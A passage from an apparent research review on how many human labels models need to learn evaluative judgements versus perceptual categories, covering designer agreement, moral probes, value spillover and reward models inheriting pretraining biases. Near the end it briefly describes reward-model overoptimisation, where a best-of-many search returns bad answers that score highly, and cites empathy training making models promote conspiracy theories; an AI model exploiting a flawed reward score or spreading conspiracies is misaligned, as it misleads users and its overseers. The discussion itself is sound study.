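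The same arithmetic applies to telling two breeds of dog apart, so a large saving from active learning would not show that evaluative concepts are special. The saving is also unreliable. Hakimi and colleagues tested four ways of selecting comments, with the labellers held fixed, and none consistently beat random sampling. The best method, which picks the comments whose classification is least certain, ended 1.6 points ahead with human labels and 0.2 points ahead with GPT-5.2's. Doubling the number of labels adds 1.4 points, so even the larger gain is equivalent to having only about twice as many labels.

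Rarity probably explains much of the difference. Hakimi and colleagues had already used a language model to remove comments that were not about immigration, and about a fifth of the rest were hostile. By contrast, a developer would expect fewer than four cases of clickbait in 400 random adverts. Choosing which items to label helps when the alternative is labelling hundreds of plainly innocent ones, and it would help just as much with a rare perceptual category, such as a rare species of fish.

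### What the model knew beforehand

Selecting borderline adverts works only if the first model is roughly right about where the border lies. If the model confidently misjudges an advert that is far from any overlap between clusters, no expert ever sees that advert. The test adverts come from the same selection, so the final score would not reflect the mistake.

The results for the two Gemini models also point to prior knowledge. Both went through the same procedure, but only the larger one benefited. Krause and Chang do not say why, and two models is a very small sample, but if a few hundred borderline cases were enough to teach the concept from nothing, the smaller model should have improved too. The labels more likely corrected a rough idea of clickbait that the larger model already had. GPT-5.2 did even better without a labelled training set, since classifiers trained on its labels did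 about as well as those trained on people's labels.

Written instructions supply some of that knowledge, but label counts don't include them. Bensaid and colleagues found that giving an image classifier the name of a class helped it as much as several photographs did. A policy that defines clickbait helps a moderation model in the same way.

A count of 250 examples therefore doesn't show that "unsafe advert" is a simple concept. The dilemmas about driverless cars show the opposite mismatch. Just 28 numbers described the players' judgements almost as well as anything could, but a network trained from scratch still needed about 100,000 decisions to learn them.

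## Studies that ask both kinds of question about similar material

A learning curve for clickbait and one for flowers differ in the items, the raters and the model, as well as in the question asked. A more direct test keeps the first three roughly fixed and varies the question. If people say both what is in a set of pictures and how good the pictures are, a gap in how well a model learns the two sets of answers has far fewer possible explanations. Wang and colleagues did this only in part, because they split their tests into objective and subjective ones but used only evaluative training labels. A few other studies come closer to a direct test.

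### Ten designers and nine criteria

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare posters, logos, flyers and similar graphics from four image generators. For each prompt, a designer saw the four generators' images in all six possible pairs, without knowing which generator had produced which image.

One panel of five designers judged overall preference, mood, colour harmony, typographic craft and visual hierarchy (whether the layout draws the eye to the right things in the right order). The other five judged overall preference and three criteria that anyone can check against the prompt: whether the requested colours appeared, the elements were in the requested places, and the requested text was there and correctly spelled.

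Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which for two designers is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If A is the raw agreement, the correlation is A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1. The noise multiplier for random flips is 1/(2A − 1), or one divided by the rank correlation.

| Criterion | Mean rank correlation | Raw agreement | Noise multiplier |
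|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text correct | 0.224 | 61% | 4.5 |
| Elements in the requested places | 0.182 | 59% | 5.5 |
| Overall preference (prompt panel) | 0.163 | 58% | 6.1 |
| Overall preference (aesthetics panel) | 0.159 | 58% | 6.3 |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% | 6.8 |
| Requested colours present | 0.144 | 57% | 6.9 |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% | 7.8 |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% | 8.4 |
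| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% | 9.7 |

Designers agreed most about a nearly factual criterion and least about a matter of taste, but the difference is modest. If their disagreements were random, learning colour harmony would take a little over twice as many labels as learning whether the text was correct. The order also does not follow a clean line between facts and values. Mood was level with the presence of the requested colours, and overall preference, the thinnest evaluation on the list, came slightly above both. (Each figure rests on 80 prompts, so chance could easily move it by 0.02 or 0.03.)

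Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so some of the differences may come from the prompts rather than the questions. The two panels were also made up of different people. That probably matters less, since members agreed with others on their own panel about overall preference at a similar rate in both panels.

The factual criteria may also have looked more contentious than they were, because designers had to click "I prefer left" or "I prefer right" and could not choose a tie. If both posters spelled every word correctly, two designers could still give different answers, even if neither saw any difference in the spelling. This may be why they agreed about correct text only as often as users of the website MovieLens agree about films, where the rank correlation is 0.216. Asking whether a single poster's text matched the prompt would probably have produced much more agreement.

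*TASTE* includes one comparison with the same people and the same images. On the prompts for overall preference, designers also marked each image as having no hallucination (content that departed from the prompt), a minor one or a major one. Krippendorff's alpha for these marks was only 0.14 for one panel and 0.17 for the other, slightly below the 0.19 or so for their rankings, even though hallucination seems a more factual question than which design is better. The designers disagreed mostly about whether a small departure counted at all, and the share of images that a designer marked as having a major hallucination ranged from 3% to 26%. The alphas for the marks and the rankings use different scales and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people can disagree as much about a descriptive question with a vague boundary as about a question of taste.

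Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common taste, with individual noise, rather than belonging to opposing camps. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, and the designers produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. But a low rate of cycles can't rule out two camps. If five designers belong to two camps, each with a fixed ranking, the larger camp wins every vote, so the majority's preferences match that camp's ranking and contain no cycles.

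### How well models predicted the designers

None of the nine existing systems that Zhu and colleagues tested did much better than guessing. The best was HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, which matched the majority of the five designers on 54.3% of pairs. A small network trained on the designers' own judgements, on top of a frozen pretrained model, reached 61.1%. The dataset has 4,320 pairs with five judgements each, so training on a few thousand pairs judged by the designers predicted their preferences better than HPSv2.1's much larger training set did.

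HPSv2.1 averaged 53.8% on matters of taste (mood, hierarchy, harmony and typographic craft) and 53.2% on the three factual criteria, which designers could check against the prompt. Both averages are so close to chance, though, that they would show little of any real difference between the two kinds of criteria.

Zhu and colleagues compare the trained network's 61.1% accuracy with a ceiling of 74.1% for human raters and see substantial room for improvement. However, their ceiling compares each designer's vote with a majority that includes that vote. Five people choosing at random would score 69% this way. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36% and split three to two on 47%. If each designer is instead compared with the other four, and ties count as half a match, the ceiling is about 60%. A sixth designer would probably do slightly better against the majority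 of all five, so the network was about as accurate as another designer would be.

The model may still have had plenty to learn. It matched the majority on 65% of unanimous pairs and 60% of three-to-two splits, but a model that had learned the shared taste well should do much better on unanimous pairs than on split ones. The 61.1% also slightly overstates its accuracy, because it is the highest score among several versions tested on the same validation data.

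### Judging a fact and judging a violation

Balagopalan and colleagues asked one group to judge the factual features of photographs and comments, and another to judge whether the same items violated a rule. Their pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Any one feature was enough for a violation, so the factual answers determined the verdict, and the two groups should have found violations equally often.

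People who judged whether an item broke a rule were more lenient in all four settings than people who reported whether it had the features the rule forbids. For meals and pets, the share who found a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower than the share who reported at least one forbidden feature. For clothing and comments, the gap was under eight points. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments.

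A third group answered the factual questions after being told what their answers were for, such as deciding whether the dogs would be out of place in small indoor spaces. Their answers still differed from the verdicts, so missing context doesn't explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict could harm somebody, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world.

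They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested all of them on the verdicts. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, using the factual labels lowered accuracy by the same amount as removing 50% to 95% of the data or adding 20% to 40% label noise. These two estimates are fairly consistent. Removing that much data divides the number of labels by 2 to 20, and under the formula for random flips, that much noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 2.8 to 25.

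A developer who trains a moderation system on cheap factual labels could therefore waste most of them. Collecting more would not help much, because the factual labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Using a small number of verdicts to set a stricter cut-off for finding a violation would probably correct only part of the error, because the gap is not purely one of leniency. Opinions about the features also did not map directly onto opinions about the rule.

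These results don't show that verdicts take more labels to learn, because both kinds of classifier were tested on verdicts and only one was trained on them. A classifier trained on verdicts and tested on facts might have done just as badly.

### Forty traits of the same faces

Song, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to See People Like People*, modelled forty traits using the same images, the same number of labels and the same type of model for each. For each trait, fifteen people rated 2,222 photographs of faces from 1 to 9. Some traits, such as "happy", are close to perceptual, since a smile is visible in the picture, while others, such as "attractive" and "trustworthy", are evaluative. Song and colleagues fitted a simple regression for each trait on features from a network trained to recognise objects, using about 1,400 of the faces for training.

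The predictions were more accurate for traits that raters agreed about more, with a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and agreement across the forty traits. Raters agreed most about "happy" and least about "unfamiliar", which is hardly an evaluative trait. For "attractive", the predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the average human rating. Agreement could differ even between opposite ends of one trait, as raters agreed much more about who looked sociable (0.74) than about who looked introverted (0.50).

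A correlation of 0.98 leaves only about 4% of the variation between traits to be explained by anything else, including whether the trait is evaluative. Part of this result is arithmetic, because the average of fifteen ratings is noisier when raters disagree, so even a perfect model would have a lower correlation with it. But that is what one would expect if the questions differed mainly in the lowest measured error a model could reach. The study used one training-set size, so it can't show whether the models approached that minimum faster for some traits than for others.

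### Predicting beauty from features for recognising objects

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested whether networks trained only on visual tasks already contain enough information to predict how people feel about a picture. They used 900 images that people had rated for beauty, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the picture made them feel) and arousal (how strongly it stirred them). For each of 72 networks trained to recognise objects, they froze the network and fitted a linear regression from its activations to the average ratings. They tested the fit by predicting each image's ratings from a regression fitted to all the other images.

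| | Beauty | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average network's correlation with the group's ratings | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.688 |
| Average person's correlation with the rest of the group | 0.752 | 0.643 | 0.481 |
| Reliability of the group average | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.963 |
| Share of explainable variance that the average network explains | 57% | 45% | 51% |

Reliability is measured by splitting the raters in half and comparing the halves' averages, with a correction for the smaller groups. It sets the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy to expect. For beauty, the share of explainable variance accounted for is 0.746² / 0.989², or 57%. The best purely visual network explained 73%, averaged over these ratings and a second set of beauty ratings.

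In the other comparison in the table, the average network predicted the group's beauty ratings about as well as one typical person's ratings did. This took fewer than 900 labelled images, although each label averaged many people's ratings. Networks with random weights did much worse. Of 24 visual training tasks, object and scene recognition produced the best features for predicting all three kinds of rating.

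Agreement among raters only partly explained how well the networks predicted each rating. People agreed much more about valence than about arousal, but the networks predicted arousal slightly better. The features evidently suited some questions more than others. Beauty, the most plainly aesthetic of the three ratings, was the easiest to predict, even after allowing for differences in reliability.

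Models trained on language as well as images predicted beauty ratings better. The best version of CLIP explained 87% of the explainable variance in the ratings, though it had also trained on far more images than most of the vision-only models. An advantage remained when the researchers compared models with the same design and training images. Still, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) reports that vision-only models account for the vast majority of the explainable variance. These results do not fit well with the claim that an outsider with only neutral descriptions could not predict evaluations, at least for the beauty of photographs.

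Individual taste was harder to predict. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each person's roughly 225 ratings, the average correlation for beauty was 0.43, and for one person it was slightly below zero. The networks did best on people whose taste was close to the group's.

A regression trained to predict beauty in one kind of picture also did not always predict it well in another. When trained on landscapes from one collection, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with ratings of landscapes in a second collection. When trained on faces, the correlation with ratings of the second collection's images was only 0.055. A model that predicts beauty well on familiar material may therefore have learned something specific to that material, such as which landscapes people like.

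Conwell and colleagues' results show that features for recognising things also support evaluations. They did not ask a perceptual question about the same images, such as whether a picture contains water, and fit it in the same way, so their results do not show whether evaluations need more labels than perceptual categories.

### A reward that nobody judged

One recent result seems to show that rewards are far easier to learn than facts. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) studied agents that practise inside a learned model of their surroundings. Such an agent needs a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after an action, and a reward model, which predicts how much reward the action will bring. The researchers trained both models on 2,000 to 200,000 samples from the same artificial world.

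The reward error fell with an exponent of 0.96 and the dynamics error with an exponent of 0.11. Over that range, a hundred times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about 83 and the dynamics error by a factor of 1.7. Halving the reward error would take about twice the data, and halving the dynamics error about 545 times the data.

But this experiment involved no human judgments. The reward was the output of a small neural network with random weights, so it did not express an evaluation. It was also one number per sample, whereas the dynamics model had to predict twelve. Timor and colleagues mention this difference as a likely reason for the gap and say the ratio depends on the sizes and networks they chose.

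The learners' design may matter even more. The artificial world squeezed each of the twelve numbers into the range from −1 to 1 as a last step. The network learning to predict them had no such step, so it could not match its target exactly, whereas the network learning the reward could. That would keep the dynamics error above some minimum, and a curve fitted without allowing for that minimum would have a misleadingly low exponent. In another set of artificial worlds, with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, the exponents for dynamics and reward were both close to 1. The ninefold gap is therefore specific to one set-up and is not evidence about human values.

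### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares learning curves for a perceptual question and an evaluative question about the same items, using the same model and increasing numbers of labels. Much of the necessary data already exists. Balagopalan and colleagues have twenty factual answers and twenty verdicts for each of their 2,000 items per setting. An experimenter could train one copy of a pretrained model to predict whether most people saw a forbidden feature, and another to predict whether most people found a violation. Each copy would train on 50, 100, 200 and so on up to about 1,000 items, and be tested on labels of the same kind it was trained on.

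This would be an unusually close match, because the same three features decide both answers. It would also test values only narrowly, because the raters were applying somebody else's rule. Raters would have to use their own standards to answer a third question, such as whether the dog would make a good companion in a small flat. The perceptual questions should also range from easy to hard, to separate difficulty from evaluation.

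A comparison of the two kinds of question also needs to control for noise in the labels. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time on the perceptual question and 73% on the evaluative one. If their errors are random, reversing a random 14% or so of the perceptual training labels would make them as noisy as the evaluative ones. If the two learning curves then matched, noise would be enough to explain the original gap. If the evaluative question still took more examples to learn, that would be some evidence that its boundary is harder to learn. People disagree mostly on close calls, not at random, so a better experiment would also include a perceptual question on which they naturally disagree, such as a dog's age.

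Both questions should have about the same share of "yes" answers, so their labels carry similar amounts of information. Ideally, the same people would answer both, some weeks apart and in random order. Because fitted exponents and floors are unstable, the experimenter should report how many labels it takes to close, say, 90% of the gap between guessing and the rater ceiling for each question.

Testing models without pretraining would take a much larger dataset. One candidate is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. *Facial Attributes* (2018) describes training a separate network for each attribute on the same set of about 160,000 faces. Two of the attributes, "Male" and "Attractive", each have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative test labels. Repeating that training on random subsets would give a perceptual and an evaluative learning curve from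 the same photographs.

CelebA's labels are the weak point. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) points out that nobody has documented how the dataset's makers produced them or how consistent they are. Cleaning up the labels for one visible feature, a slightly open mouth, made networks more accurate at recognising it. An experimenter would need several new ratings per face, at least for the test set, because otherwise a slow learning curve for "Attractive" could simply reflect careless labelling.

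The test set must also be large. Suppose both models are about 80% accurate and each doubling of the labels adds 1.4 points, as it did for comments about immigrants. If one question needs twice as many labels as the other to reach the same accuracy, the two models will differ by only 1.4 points when trained on the same number of labels. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 6,500 test items. Balagopalan and colleagues set aside about 600 items per setting for testing, which would be enough to detect a tenfold difference in the number of labels needed, but not a twofold one.

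## How few labels suffice on top of a pretrained model

Conwell and colleagues could predict beauty ratings from fewer than 900 pictures because their networks had already learned a great deal about pictures. If a pretrained model already separates good cases from bad ones, the developer needs labels only to identify that distinction among the many the model has learned.

### Choosing a direction

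A pretrained model's activations for an item form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose good answers cluster around one point in this space and bad answers around another. A simple way to find the direction from bad to good is to average the points for the labelled good answers and subtract the average for the labelled bad ones. A classifier can then score a new answer by how far it lies along that direction.

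A toy calculation gives the number of labels this takes. Suppose the space has 2,048 dimensions, each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and the clusters' centres are a distance D apart. With n labelled examples of each kind, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is about

D / √(D² + 4,096/n).

The classifier's accuracy on new items equals the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than its mean plus D × cosine / 2 standard deviations.

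| Labelled examples of each kind | Accuracy, centres 6 apart | Accuracy, centres 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| 32 | 92.0% | 56.9% |
| 128 | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 75.9% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% | 84.1% |

The same 64 labels give 92% accuracy on one model and 57% on the other. Pretraining determines how far apart the centres are, and the formula is the same whether the label is "good" or "dog". (Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of dimensions, so real models often need fewer labels than this.)

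A classifier can also be accurate when its estimated direction is far from the true one. With 32 examples of each kind and centres 6 apart, the two directions differ by about 62 degrees. The classifier still sorts 92% of ordinary items correctly, but it could perform badly on items unlike those in either cluster.

### The same labels on different models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, kept the labeled examples fixed and varied the amount of pretraining. The examples were 32 pairs of sentences for each of six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each pair had one morally loaded sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length and topic. Linear probes learned to tell the two apart from the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model with published copies saved during pretraining. Their accuracy was 51% on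 the untrained model, no better than guessing, and rose to 73% after 1,000 steps of pretraining and 97% after 5,000.

The number of labels needed therefore measures how much is left to learn after pretraining. It would be a mistake to say that a concept "takes 32 pairs", or that an image classifier learns a class from a few photographs, without naming the pretrained model.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to turn a general model into a judge for comparing chatbot answers, using at most 130 labelled examples and without changing the model's weights. A program runs the model on the examples and records the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. It averages these outputs and searches for the heads whose averages are most useful. When the model judges a new answer, the program inserts the averages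 at those heads and records the probability that the model outputs "Yes", meaning that the answer meets the criteria.

On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72.0%, its score when simply asked to judge, to 77.2%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model of similar size, rose from 57.9% to 68.8%, a larger gain that still left it below Qwen's starting score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, included for reference, scored 87.6%, so using a better model helped more than adding the labels.

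With the labels, LLaVA's accuracy on the safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the test set of questions about images, rose from 5% to 82%. Guessing would score 50%, so the 5% may mean that the model could already tell the two answers apart but consistently chose the wrong one. If so, a few labels may have been enough to reverse its choice. Refusals or unusable replies could also produce a very low score. In the other six categories, which include mathematics and coding, the model scored between 49% and 55% even with the labels, so they did not teach it to reliably recognise correct answers there.

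### When a model groups actions as people do

A model can also learn from fewer labels if its similarity judgements match people's. For example, if it groups stealing a coin with refusing to pay a taxi driver, it can learn something about both from a bad rating of either one. Researchers call this match "representational alignment".

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested its effect on learning. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or giving a customer the table she had reserved. Twenty people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the actions were.

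A simple learning program then played a game of 1,000 steps with 25 of the actions. At each step, it picked one of ten actions and received roughly the average human rating of that action as a reward. Its only other information was a table, taken from a language model, of how similar all 50 actions were to each other. It predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. It then played again with the other 25 actions, without learning anything further, to test whether what it had learned carried over.

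Programs did better when their similarity tables were closer to people's. The correlation between this closeness and the average moral rating of the actions the programs chose was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on unseen actions. When Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's table towards the human one, performance improved for every model, which makes it more likely that the similarity judgements caused the improvement.

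The better-aligned programs clearly chose fewer actions rated below 50 when tested on unseen actions, but they chose slightly more of them while learning about morality. This qualifies the claim by Wynn and colleagues that such programs also learn more safely. They explain that the extra choices were mostly just below the cut-off, and that the programs made far fewer seriously bad choices.

A control experiment indicates roughly how large the effect can be. It compared the human similarity table with one based only on each description's character count.

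| What the program had to learn | Similarity table | Low-rated choices while learning (of 1,000) | Low-rated choices on unseen actions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 38 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 594 | 438 |
| Length of description | Human | 72 | 476 |
| Length of description | Length | 31 | 531 |

With human similarity judgements, ratings of 25 actions were enough for the program to avoid nearly all the bad ones among 25 new actions. When trained to prefer longer descriptions, the same program failed to do so reliably on new ones, even though length can be checked by counting. This learner needed fewer labels for an evaluative concept than for a descriptive one because its initial representation grouped actions by what matters morally and ignored their length. The length-based similarity table did no better on new descriptions, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to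 a few unlucky splits of the 50 actions.

They repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including honesty, compassion and fairness. Alignment with people helped on unseen actions for every quality except an action's difficulty, arguably the least evaluative of them. They suspect that difficulty varies too much with a person's abilities. The experiment covered only 50 actions from one category of moral questions, and the ratings were much less noisy than a single rater's would be. When nine chat models played the game directly, most chose fewer than one immoral action per run on average, so they had little to learn from the ratings.

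### Probes for moral concepts

Reblitz-Richardson also compared moral themes with other concepts by training six more probes on sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, again with 32 pairs each. At their best layer, all twelve probes classified every test sentence correctly, so the comparison found no evidence that moral themes need more labels than tense does. The test was weak, though, because it used only eight pairs of sentences per theme, and a probe with a perfect score on 16 sentences could have a true accuracy as low as 79%.

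To test whether 32 pairs gave a stable direction, Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly drew 32 pairs at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and retrained the probe each time. In the middle and later layers, the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original in nearly every case. A second set of probes, for dilemmas between two moral themes, were trained on only 16 pairs each, and almost all of them passed a looser threshold of 0.7.

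This test makes the directions look more stable than they are. Each redrawn set contains about 20 of the same 32 pairs, so the two directions are estimated from largely the same sentences. Cosines were much lower when the comparison used separately written material. In a larger version of the model, directions estimated from five published vignettes per theme had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions from the original sentences, though this is more than chance would produce in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Five vignettes give a very noisy estimate, so the low cosines don't rule out a single true direction for each theme, but they make it doubtful that 32 pairs had located it precisely.

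The probes' task was also easier than moral judgment. They distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, which only requires detecting that a sentence is about something like cruelty or betrayal. A probe that does this perfectly may still be unable to tell a kind act from a cruel one.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes on 720 short, abstract texts about each of ten values, including curiosity, equality and courage. In all six models tested, the probes also detected these values in stories about concrete events and in the reasoning behind decisions. For example, a story about children spending hours deciphering an old diary illustrates curiosity without using the word. Pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction also shifted the model's choices between concrete options.

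The 720 texts supplied about 36,000 labels per value, because GPT-4o scored every word or part of a word for relevance to the value. Zhang and colleagues report no results for smaller training sets, so a much smaller set might have been enough. These probes, too, detect that a value is relevant, not whether an act is good.

### A moral direction or a general one

A direction learned from a few examples of right and wrong acts may not be specifically moral. Wrong acts also tend to be unpleasant, so a probe could learn either property.

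In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities. They wrote 227 pairs of phrases that differ by one to three words or word parts. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence, manners, craftsmanship or reasoning, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. The rest describe things without judging anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs.

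For each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues first found the ten attention heads that seemed most important for moral verdicts. They then ran the model on the worse phrase in each pair while copying in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the change in moral pairs as in pairs about prudence or manners. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00. Without "morally", it was 0.90, so if anything the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs.

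Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of learned features. Some features that seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones were responding to the single word "morally". When a prompt ended in that word, these features responded to a phrase about a harvest 70% to 99% as strongly as to a moral phrase. Without the word, they hardly responded even to moral phrases.

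These findings support the view that few labels are needed, but make it less clear what the labels teach. Liga and colleagues calculated a direction only from non-moral judgements, about things like tents and party manners, and it also shifted moral verdicts in all 14 models. Its cosine with the direction calculated from moral judgements was between 0.72 and 0.94. A developer could therefore approximate a direction for "wrong" using labels that never mention morality. But the same direction also shifted verdicts about harvests, so it seems to represent something like "good or bad" in general. To teach a model to distinguish wrong from merely unlucky or rude, a developer would need labels for cases that are wrong but not unlucky or rude, and vice versa.

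The models do contain the information for that finer distinction. When asked what kind of matter a phrase was about, they gave the highest probability to the human annotators' chosen standard in 81% to 92% of cases, against 20% by chance. But this information had only a small effect on verdicts. In seven of eight models, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11%, and had less effect or none on other preferences.

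The shared component that Reblitz-Richardson found may be related. The directions for the six moral themes had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for the six non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this overlap might reflect emotional charge rather than morality, but did not test this. Liga and colleagues studied different models, but their results make a general evaluative component more plausible.

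### Labels for one value affect others

If several values share directions, training a model on labels for one should change its behaviour on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, 2026) measured this for 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For each value, they trained copies of four base models on 4,000 comparisons in which one answer fitted the value better. They then tested how each copy handled conflicts among 66 values, including the one it was trained on.

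The spillover score is the share of the remaining gap that training closes. If a model acted on honesty in 60% of the relevant situations before training on fairness and 80% afterwards, training closed half of the remaining 40-point gap, so the score is 0.5. If honesty fell, the score would be negative.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the activations for the two values predicted them much better, at 0.45, but a perfect measure of similarity could have reached 0.89. One can get such activations by averaging the model's activations on answers that support a value and subtracting the average for answers that oppose it, as in the toy calculation.

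Labels for one value can thus reduce the number needed for another, so adding up the number needed for each value separately would overstate the total. This spillover can also be harmful. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer may then need more labels to undo the unintended change.

Yao and colleagues proved that a reward that draws on few of a model's features can need far fewer comparisons, so it would help to know how many independent directions human preferences use. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits preferences into orthogonal components, ordered by how much of the variation in the data each accounts for. The method can combine these components to suit a particular user without further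 training, which should keep down the number of labels needed per person.

But the method produces 2,048 or 4,096 components, and Luo and colleagues did not examine them individually, so they leave open whether the last hundred capture noise or meaningful subtleties. Principal component analysis can return as many components as the data have dimensions even if only a handful matter, so the large number is not evidence that preferences are complicated. The method's success doesn't mean that they are simple, either. It would be more useful to know how accurately the first 10 or 100 components predict people's choices on new comparisons.

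Liu and colleagues also sorted 266 values into four clusters, roughly about relationships, rigour, society and integrity. Two values in the same cluster can still differ in many ways, so the four clusters do not mean that values have four dimensions. A person who disagrees with the model about one value would have to supply labels that separate it from its neighbours.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

A pretrained model's existing judgements save labels only if the developer wants those judgements. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while another built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both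 on the same comparisons.

To test this more widely, Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models, 54 versions of the question, and a dictionary that psychologists had compiled of words about "agency" (such as freedom and success) and "communion" (such as love and friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the top ten for both groups. On average, the top ten for Gemma-based models included five words about communion and none about agency, while the top ten for Llama-based models included between three and four about communion and two or three about agency. The pretrained language models already differed in the same way before they were trained on preferences.

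Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of small reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical settings and the same 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data narrowed the gap between the two, which faded at roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank over about the first third of training and then stayed the same, though the models had not yet seen every comparison once.

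Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons may not be enough in general. Reward models built on Qwen had an even stronger preference for communion words than those built on Gemma, and 106,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either of the others. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed greatly. Their training method included a term that preserved the original model's ability to generate text, which might have preserved its biases too, but nobody has tested this explanation.

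Models can have these biases even when they relate values to each other in broadly similar ways. Liu and colleagues found that the Olmo and Qwen base models they studied were mostly consistent in which values they treated as similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. Two models could both place friendship close to love and far from ambition, but differ in which of the three they rank highest.

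### Selecting a judgement and changing one

A few dozen labels were enough to find a moral theme in a model's activations, while 100,000 comparisons were barely enough to remove a preference for one kind of word. The two figures measure different things, but a simple formula can show how both could be true. Bensaid and colleagues treated the name of an image class as if it were worth a certain number of photographs. Similarly, suppose that a model's existing judgement is worth κ labels. After training, its judgement is

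(m × what the labels say + κ × what the model already thought) / (m + κ),

where m counts only the labels that bear on the question. If the model was right to begin with, it needs no labels at all. If it was wrong, halving the error takes κ relevant labels, and removing 90% of it takes 9κ. With κ = 100, halving the error takes 100 relevant labels. But if only one comparison in a thousand bears on the question, a developer would have to collect 100,000 comparisons to get them.

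Christian and colleagues used comparisons from general datasets of chatbot answers, and presumably few of these concerned whether love is greater than freedom. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a value is hard to change when labels address it directly. One of their checks suggests the opposite. They trained a small Gemma language model on 360 examples in which the answer to questions like "What is the greatest thing ever?" was one of ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition". The model then answered all nine held-out versions of the question with one of those words, a change that tens of thousands of general comparisons might not have produced. However, this was a language model, not a reward model, and the test questions were very similar to the training ones, so the change may not have extended far beyond them.

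The formula is not specific to values. An image classifier also starts with biases from pretraining, and labelled photographs will be slow to correct a bias that few of them test. To find out whether such biases are slower to correct for values, an experimenter could train classifiers for "dog" on two different pretrained models with the same photographs, and measure how many labels they need before they agree about unusual animals.

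A developer can use a few labels to pick out a judgement that a model already has, much as Google's developers did with a few hundred labelled adverts. Changing a judgement may take a great many labels, unless the developer knows which judgement to change and collects labels about it. Ordinary tests may not reveal a problem, because reward models built on Llama and Gemma can score similarly on RewardBench and still disagree about what the greatest thing in the world is.

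## Whether the learned boundary holds when a system optimises against it

A test set measures how often a learned score is right about typical items, but a system that searches for the highest score will find unusual ones. Suppose one chatbot answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a higher score from a reward model than any good answer. A test on 1,000 random answers would probably miss the problem, but a chatbot that writes 10,000 answers to each question and returns the highest-scoring one will return a bad answer 63% of the time.

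### True quality rises, then falls

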